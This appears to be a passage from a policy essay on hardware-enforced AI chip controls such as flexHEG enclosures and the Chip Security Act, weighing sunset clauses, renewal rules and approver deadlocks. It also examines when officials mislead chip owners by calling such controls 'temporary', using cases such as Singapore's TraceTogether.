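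Aarne and Petrie can still imagine a use for a ratchet after a major AI accident that convinced governments AI was dangerous but left them unsure how dangerous. Governments might then halt advanced research and put the first restricted chips in data centres that only ran approved models. The chips would block any large computation not on a list of exceptions, and the list would grow as researchers learned what was safe.

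Even then, the rule would weaken faster than anyone intended, because better algorithms make a fixed cap less restrictive. Aarne and Petrie accept this but note that older chips without flexHEGs would cause the same problem anyway. A ratchet therefore suits a control that should fade over a few years, but would be a poor choice for a danger that might grow.

### Who the safeguards protect

A system that could stop many of the world's AI chips would invite abuse, so Aarne and Petrie propose several protections. Governments would put flexHEG enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices. They would commit, perhaps in their constitutions, to using it only against genuine threats to international security. Several states would have to consent to any change in the rules.

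Some versions of the system would also require a separate licence for each chip, which would let an authority single out one owner. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that an owner's chips would stop only if all of those states refused. If chips had to contact a trusted server to prove their location, Petrie and colleagues would let them use servers run by several states and would hide each chip's identity from the server's operator. They admit that an operator could defeat this anonymity by ignoring any chip that didn't identify itself.

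These measures mostly protect states from one another, though an owner benefits when the approvers disagree. If the United States, China and the bloc all wanted a rule that harmed a data centre in Malaysia, only a baseline ruleset would stand in their way. The data centre would need a court or an independent reviewer outside the chip, with the power to tell the approvers that a rule was unjustified.

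Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments which come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons will impose some oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could make it more private and more multilateral. This is fair if chip rules replace more intrusive measures. But Aarne and Petrie expect that some tracking and inspection would still be necessary, because nobody could fully trust the tamper protection without supervision. Chip owners might therefore face both the chip rules and the inspections.

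A state that makes chips couldn't rewrite the ruleset alone, but it could gradually leave the system by going back to making AI chips without the enclosure, and the others would have time to react. No state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie mention that states could deliberately spread production so that none could make such chips on its own, which would remove this way of leaving.

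A state that only buys chips could renounce the agreement, but the chips in its data centres would still need the approvers' signatures every three months. A right to withdraw would mean little unless the chips could do something useful afterwards. The baseline ruleset is the most plausible compromise, since a departing state would keep ordinary computing but lose the ability to train the largest models.

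### A permanent institution with expiring rules

Some parts of a chip control work badly if they stop and start. If a registry lapsed for a year, its records of chip movements would have a permanent gap. Somebody also has to maintain the signing keys, fix security flaws and inspect factories for as long as the chips are in use. Rules on what owners may do with their chips are better suited to expiry, because a compute threshold goes out of date within years and an early rule may be a mistake.

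The time it takes to replace hardware also favours a lasting institution. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it might take one to four years to build flexHEG features into the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for leading AI development. That is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. On this rough estimate, a law creating the system with a five-year sunset clause could expire before most of the important chips had the hardware.

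A mixed design would therefore make the institution permanent and let its rules expire. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, did something similar. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, its members started in 1964 with interim agreements that favoured the United States, which held 60.1% of the votes, although important decisions needed a supermajority. The other members accepted these terms in return for a commitment to renegotiate.

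Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969, when talks on permanent terms began. Members argued longest over moving management of the network from an American company to the organisation itself. The talks ended in 1971, but the interim terms applied until the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. The permanent agreements capped any one member's vote at 40%.

The promise to renegotiate was therefore real, and the United States gave up some control. But every member gained from having satellites, while a chip agreement would mainly restrict its members, so a party that disliked the interim terms would have less reason to wait for new ones. Intelsat also shows that a permanent body can end. It became a private company in 2001, after competition from regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables had reduced the need for it. Forethought's *What an international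 project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on this history in proposing a joint AI project, and tries to avoid locking in major decisions.

The mixed design needs a procedure that keeps renewal of the expiring rules from becoming automatic. After the September 11 attacks, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed one for emergency powers. A simple majority of legislators could keep a state of emergency going for about two months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60%.

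If 72% of legislators always support a power, ordinary majority voting renews it forever, while Ackerman's escalating supermajority rule ends it the first time renewal requires 80%. This strongly protects against powers that survive through habit, but it also lets just over a fifth of the legislature end a control while the danger remains. Ackerman had temporary emergencies in mind. For a risk that may last decades, the increases would have to be years apart, and the final threshold would probably have to be lower than 80%.

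The escalator also works badly inside a flexHEG. With three approvers, a 60% threshold requires two signatures and a 70% threshold requires all three, so the system is back to unanimity after one step. If a lapse locks the chips, each increase in the threshold also makes a lockdown more likely. The escalator protects owners only if a lapse lifts the limit, so the vote on whether to keep a limit has to be separate from the quarterly update that keeps the chips current.

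The table below shows how the parts might fit together. The durations are illustrative.

| Part of the system | Duration | Who renews it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority, with court review and an independent reviewer | No end date, with a public review every five years | No renewal needed; legislators or treaty members can amend or repeal it | It continues |
| Registry of chips | As long as the authority; each record ends when the chip is retired | No renewal needed; the reviewer audits it yearly | It continues, and staff delete the records of retired chips |
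| Location checks | Three years | Legislators, or an assembly of treaty members: a majority the first time, then 60%, then 70% | The manufacturer removes the checks, and the chips keep working |
| Use limits, such as a cap on training runs | Two years, enforced through three-month rulesets | All approvers; a majority can extend the term once, by a year | A missed update puts the chip on the baseline ruleset; at the end of the term, the limits lift |

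Location checks can safely end by default because the authority loses some information during a lapse, and the next vote can bring the checks back. Use limits are harder to end by default, because a flexHEG chip keeps them until the approvers sign a ruleset that lifts them, and approvers who can't agree on anything else may not agree on that either. The approvers would therefore have to sign the release when they adopt the limits. The permanent institution could hold the release and publish it if the term ended without a renewal, or destroy it if the approvers renewed. The institution would have to guard the release well, because a leaked copy would lift the limits on any chip that had not yet installed a newer ruleset.

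### Permanence by another name?

A critic could say that this design is a permanent control whose expiry dates are a formality. Israel is a good example, having been in a state of emergency since 1948. According to *Permanent Emergency*, the Knesset can renew the declaration annually, and the emergency regulations that the government makes under it last three months unless the Knesset extends them. The Supreme Court has limited how the government uses these powers. Despite these limits, renewing the emergency has become routine.

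So expiry dates on the rules are not enough alone. The mixed design differs from Israel's in that each renewal of a location check is harder to win than the last, and the use limits end unless every approver wants to keep them. An independent reviewer could also recommend ending a rule, which the first reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws was not allowed to do. These safeguards would not end a rule that all the voters like. The United States and China might both be happy to renew a cap that held back everybody else, and the approvers would then easily reach unanimity. To prevent that, the assembly that votes on renewal would have to include the states whose data centres bear the burden.

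The critic is right that the authority itself would be permanent, and its supporters would have to defend it openly as such. A release would count as an ending only if it were complete. If the approvers lifted a cap but the chip still needed a new signature every three months, they could restore the cap at the next update. A released chip would have to run without further updates, so that the approvers could restrict it again only if its owner cooperated. They could still put new limits on the next generation of chips, but they would first have to win the argument for those limits again.

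### When renewal deadlocks

The other main objection is that a system that depends on repeated agreement will eventually fail to get it, perhaps during a crisis. What happens then depends on the default, and each default gives somebody a reason to stall. If the limits lift, a state that wants to race ahead can refuse to negotiate. If the chips lock, the state with the fewest chips gains the most from refusing. If the old rules continue, as Intelsat's interim terms did, anyone who prefers them can wait.

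Aarne and Petrie consider accepting the veto openly, on the ground that AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of all the major parties. They think this would be most feasible if engineers could separate the chips used for research from those that run finished models. A deadlock would then stop research on new AI systems, while hospitals, banks and power companies kept using existing ones under the baseline ruleset. That is reasonable for a short deadlock, but a long one would amount to a worldwide halt in AI development that nobody had voted for.

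The use limits in the table instead free the owner when they lapse, but the approvers have time to prevent that. Two of the three approvers can extend the limits for one year while talks continue, but they can do this only once, so the old rules can't continue indefinitely. The approvers could also open talks a year before each term ends, which would expose bad faith while the limits still applied.

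They could reduce the remaining danger by staggering the end dates. If a quarter of the chips reached the end of their term every six months, a deadlock among the approvers would free only a quarter at a time. After each release, the approvers would see what they were losing and have six months to reach a deal before the next one. But even a quarter of the world's AI chips might be enough to train something dangerous. Governments that believed this would probably refuse to let use limits expire by default, and would have to tell chip owners plainly that those limits had no end date.

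## Does calling chip controls temporary mislead the people asked to accept them?

Suppose a US official tells the owner of a Malaysian data centre, "The location check on your chips is temporary. The law expires in five years." Both sentences could be true and still give the owner a false idea of how long the check will last. Whether the official has been honest depends on what she expects to happen in five years and how much of that she tells him.

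| Case | What the official believes | What she tells the owner | What the owner gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Her department has decided to keep the check for good | "The check will stop in five years" | What the department plans to do |
| Misleading truth | The date is real, but Congress will almost certainly renew the law | "The law expires in five years" | How likely the check is to stop |
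| Sincere promise | She will end the check, and nobody will stop her | "We will end the check in five years" | How much power she has over the decision |
| Honest forecast | Renewal is likely | "The law expires in five years, but Congress usually renews laws like this" | Nothing that she could have corrected |

Outsiders can use a department's actions as evidence of what its officials believe. If a department signs a ten-year contract for the servers that run a five-year programme, it probably expects to keep the programme.

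### Lying and misleading

A lie is usually defined as saying something you believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. True statements can also mislead, because listeners assume that a speaker has told them what matters, as the philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). If an official tells a chip owner that a law expires in 2031, the owner will assume that the official would have mentioned a strong chance of renewal.

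In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul rejects the common view that misleading is a lesser wrong than lying because the listener draws the false conclusion himself. In one example, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, he truthfully says no. Saul finds it absurd to think any better of George because he avoided a lie. By the same reasoning, an official who wants the owner to believe wrongly that the check will stop deserves no credit for using a true sentence instead of a lie.

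Saul makes an exception for settings such as a courtroom, where it is the lawyers' job to ask follow-up questions. Nvidia's lobbyists play a similar role in chip policy, and an expiry date would hardly mislead them. The Malaysian owner has no lobbyist in Washington, so the official owes him a fuller answer.

The word "temporary" can easily mislead because lawyers use it for any law with an end date, while most other people take it to mean that something won't last long. The 2017 US tax cuts had end dates that lowered their official cost. Underhill and Ayres cite a budget watchdog that accused the sponsors of hiding the true cost, since Congress would probably extend the cuts. In July 2025 Congress made most of the expiring income tax cuts for individuals permanent.

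The word "mandate" can mislead in the chip debate in the same way as "temporary". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates what the House committee's version of the bill would cost. It does not count the tracking requirements as a "mandate" on exporters, because exporters already need a licence and the law on mandates leaves out licence conditions. The office explains this, so its use of the word isn't misleading. But a sponsor who told a chipmaker that the bill imposed no mandate on its exports would be misleading it with a technically true statement.

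### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A sincere promise can fail even if the same people stay in power and want the same things. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott describe a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams to protect them. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they expect that once enough houses are there, protecting them will become the better policy, so they build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency: the best plan today includes a step that will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to take it.

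A promise to end a chip control has the same weakness. Before the control starts, the government needs chip owners or other states to accept it, and the promise helps to persuade them. Five years later they have already accepted it. Let *B* be the value to the government of another five years of the control, *C* the cost of running it, and *R* the value of being believed the next time it makes a promise. A government that weighs only these things will end the control on time only if

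*C* + *R* > *B*.

The acceptance that the promise won has dropped out of the calculation because the government already has it.

For a location check, *C* would be tiny. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's bill to require the equivalent of ten full-time staff, at a total cost of about $2.4 million a year. Ending the check would save almost nothing, and the official who ended it would be blamed if chips then turned up in China. The credibility of the promise therefore depends on *R*. A government has some reason to protect its reputation if it expects to sell chips to the same countries for decades in competition with Chinese suppliers, but very little if it needs a partner's agreement only once.

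A change of government adds to the problem, because one Congress can't stop the next from passing a new law and a new president may not feel bound by a predecessor's assurance. An official who knows all this and still says "we will end it" may be sincere, but she comes closer to misleading people because she leaves out the main reason to doubt her promise.

Kydland and Prescott's answer was to prefer rules that are hard to change over case-by-case judgement. For a flexHEG, that could mean signing a limit's release in advance, as in the design that combines permanent authority with expiring rules. This makes the promise to end the limit more believable because the government gives up some of its freedom to respond if the danger has grown by the release date. Officials who want to keep that freedom should not make the promise.

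### A promise about contact tracing in Singapore

In March 2020, Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app and later also a wearable token that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. Ministers assured the public that the government would use the data only to trace contacts of people with Covid. According to Manila Bulletin's *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* (2021), privacy worries slowed take-up at first, but it reached almost 80% of residents after ministers gave these assurances and the government decided to make the system compulsory. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021) adds that the government had refused to move to the next phase of reopening until 70% of people used it.

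On 4 January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. In his *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021), Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, answered that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that police had already used the data in a murder case.

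The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, had given some of the assurances himself. He explained the next day that the phone or token encrypted the data and deleted it after 25 days, and that police could get it only by ordering somebody involved in an investigation to hand over the device. He also admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC [Criminal Procedure Code]" (Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*).

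If that is right, he made the promise sincerely but could not keep it, because the police already had the legal power to get the data when he ruled that out. But the officers on the murder case knew that police could get the data, and for some time nobody corrected the public assurance. An opposition MP called this the bigger question in a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021). Once somebody in government knew that the assurance was wrong, leaving it in place misled people, even if it was honest at first.

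The government acknowledged its error on 8 January in a statement on the digital ministry's website (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). In early February Parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape (Siew, *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good*, 2021). Balakrishnan took full responsibility but thought it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work (TODAY, *TraceTogether data use*, 2021). The new law gave people more protection than they had in 2020, but less than ministers had told them they had.

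The evidence on how this affected public trust is thin. TODAY's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021) quoted users who planned to use the system less, and a political scientist who expected take-up to suffer. Take-up would have been a poor measure of trust, since people by then needed the app or token to enter many places. *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, a survey at a large public hospital, asked open-ended questions from July 2020 to February 2021. Until December, people's comments on data security were mostly about location, which the system didn't track. After that, they were about the Criminal Procedure Code. This shows that people noticed the news, but not how much trust the government lost.

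*The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, which combined a two-round survey with interviews, helps explain why the loss could matter. People who trusted the government saw more benefit in TraceTogether and worried less about privacy. A 50-year-old woman thought the app tracked her location and couldn't see why it should, but she downloaded it because she trusted the government. A 24-year-old who distrusted the government mentioned the police revelation. Trust did much to persuade people to accept the app, and breaking an assurance reduces that trust.

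Singapore shut the system down in February 2023, as promised, and deleted the data apart from records it kept for the murder case, but it had already broken its promise about how the data would be used. Chip owners face the same risk, because a government could collect location data to catch smugglers and later use it in a tax case. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not limit use of the government's record of chip locations to smuggling cases. An end date would not stop officials from finding new uses for the record before then.

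### Would people agree if they knew?

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for this kind of case in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while the principle behind it stayed secret. One of his examples is a ruler who promises something to another state but reserves the right to break his word if his own state's interests require it. If he announced this, other states would avoid him or unite against him. John Rawls set a similar condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choosing principles for their society must assume that everybody will know them.

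The test for a chip control is whether people would still accept it if its sponsors said how long it would probably last. The sponsors might say: "This check ends in five years unless Congress renews it. Congress extended the government's power to collect business records eight times before letting it lapse. At that rate, this check has about an even chance of lasting more than 30 years."

Members of Congress would probably still vote for chip controls that they expected to outlast their end date, since they have backed the Chip Security Act, which has none. Chipmakers would not be much more hostile, because their main objections concern security and lost sales. The public is harder to judge. In Underhill and Ayres's experiment, people who read about an end date thought Congress less likely to keep a law that had failed. Some of the extra support that liberals gave to conservative bills with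 an end date may have rested on that belief. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with an added version of each bill that gave both the end date and the renewal record of similar laws. If the extra support disappeared, it had depended on people not knowing that record.

Kant thought his publicity test could show that an action was wrong but not that it was right, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. The United States is in a similar position with buyers of advanced chips. It could announce a permanent check tomorrow, and most data centres outside China would still buy the chips because nothing else is as good. The announcement would be honest, but buyers might accept the check only because they had no choice.

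### Why keep the label?

Supporters of end dates can reply that the official did not lie and helped the owner, because the law's opponents can gather evidence and get a second chance to defeat it. The law expires if legislators deadlock over renewal, as the FBI's power to obtain business records did in 2020. Even when renewal is likely, its sponsors may make concessions to avoid a small risk of losing the law entirely.

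Calling a power temporary may also do some good, because if everybody does so, officials have to justify each renewal. Officials who keep announcing that renewal is likely may make it seem normal, which is the best reason to think that a frank forecast could do harm.

But opponents get that leverage from the expiry date, and a law can have one without being called temporary. An official who says "Congress must vote on this every five years" gives opponents the same leverage and describes the law more accurately. There is also little sign that calling a law temporary stops governments from extending it. Britain's terrorism Acts had "Temporary Provisions" in their titles until 2000, and Parliament kept renewing them.

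A deadline also gives the most leverage to people who are already organised. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, originally had a ten-year limit. Congress has extended it to 11 December 2026, and the House has voted to extend it through 2035. The House provision would also update the law, for example by adding a definition of AI, so the deadline has prompted a real revision. Companies that like the law have used the deadline to ask for ten more years of it, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders in support. A Malaysian data centre that disliked a location check would find it much harder to be heard.

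So the defence justifies putting a date in the law, but not calling it temporary to people who will take that to mean short.

### Five questions to ask about a "temporary" control

An honest description of a control should answer these questions:

- **What ends?** It could be the authority, one rule, or only a duty to report.
- **Who decides?** The people bound by the control may have no vote on it.
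- **What happens if nobody acts?** A lapse could free the owner or lock the chip.
- **How often have governments renewed similar powers?** If there is no record, the sponsor should admit that.
- **Does the capability remain?** A key or sealed processor may outlast the rule it was built for.

The table applies them to four proposals.

| Question | Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | Six-month pause (2023 letter) | "Temporary guarantees" on flexHEG chips | Mixed design |
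|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ends? | Yearly assessments and the power to add enhancements; the main requirement stays | The halt on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, after at least six months | A state's promise not to build models beyond existing capabilities | Location checks after three years, use limits after two; the authority stays |
| Who decides? | Congress, or the Commerce Secretary through a waiver | The AI laboratories, or governments if they imposed the pause | The state that made the promise, or the approvers | Legislators or treaty members for checks; all approvers for use limits |
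| If nobody acts? | The requirement continues | Training resumes | A fixed-term lock ends; an enforced ruleset that lapses restricts the chip | Checks stop and use limits lift |
| Renewal record? | Export controls have outlasted every end date since 1940 | None, because the pause never began | None for AI; arms limits have sometimes held after expiry | Security powers usually renewed, with some lapses |
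| Does the capability remain? | Yes, in keys, firmware and the record of chips | The letter added nothing to any chip | Yes, for the life of the chip | The enclosure and registry remain, but a released chip runs freely |

Given these answers, nobody could honestly call the Chip Security Act temporary, and its drafters don't. Eastland reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the act, said any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", a statement that sets no time limit on the tagging. A sponsor could still mislead a foreign buyer by pointing to the waiver or to the assessments that stop after a few years, since neither releases the buyer from the controls.

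The call for a six-month pause was honest from signatories who believed six months would be enough for the laboratories to agree on safety protocols. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Someone who shared his view but signed in the hope that a short pause would become a long one would have been misleading the laboratories. The letter asked for "at least" six months, so the laboratories had fair warning that the pause might run longer, but not how much longer.

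For flexHEG chips, "temporary" describes the guarantee, not the device that enforces it. Petrie and colleagues write of states "providing temporary guarantees" during a period when the risk of losing control of AI looks high, but they don't say how long that period would last. Designers could even set the enclosure to destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Who writes the rules could also change, since Petrie and colleagues allow for anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

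Petrie and colleagues are also open about how the technology might spread. In their sketch, companies first want the hardware to protect their models from theft, and US export controls add to the demand. Governments later turn good practice into a requirement, and international rules come last. A cloud company might buy the chips to protect its own secrets and find years later that several governments could restrict what it runs on them. Because Petrie and colleagues published this plan, they pass Kant's test. A salesman who mentioned only the protection against theft would fail it, much as Singapore's ministers did when they said the data was for contact tracing alone.

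The mixed design would give its sponsors the most chances to mislead, because half of it is permanent. A sponsor could accurately say "The limit on training runs ends in two years" if the approvers had signed the release, but the owner would also need to know that the registry and the enclosure would remain and that the approvers could renew the limit. Nobody has run such a system, so there is no record of how often they would renew it. An honest sponsor could say that governments have usually renewed security powers, and that this design makes renewal harder than most designs do.

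### When "permanent" misleads

In American legislative language, "permanent" usually means only that a law has no end date. In December 2012 Congress granted Russia "permanent normal trade relations", which meant ordinary tariffs without the previous yearly review. Congress suspended them in April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no time limit either, and the United States left after 30 years. MIRI's proposed ban on training large AI models would let a state withdraw on a year's notice, so a government that told its voters the ban was permanent would be making a promise that depended on other governments staying in it.

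A permanent rule can also stay in force after it has stopped working, as a fixed cap on training runs would once algorithms had improved enough. This misleads the people the rule was meant to protect, who may press less hard for a replacement because they think they already have a lasting safeguard.

The Chip Security Act could weaken in similar ways. Its checks apply to chips under US export control, so they would cover less of the world's computing power if buyers moved to Chinese chips. The June text includes the waiver and the yearly assessment of foreign chips for this reason. The Commerce Secretary must also "routinely modify" the definition of a covered chip, so that the checks apply only to data-centre products. Calling the checks permanent might lead chip owners to overestimate how long the checks would affect them, and senators to overestimate how long the checks would catch smugglers.

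Sponsors can avoid both mistakes by stating separately how long the law lasts and how long they expect the control to be useful. For a location check, they could say, "The law has no end date. We expect the checks to be useful for as long as most advanced chips come from American companies, and we don't know how long that will be." For a limit on training runs, they could say that the authority to set one has no end date, but that they expect the current limit to be out of date within about five years.
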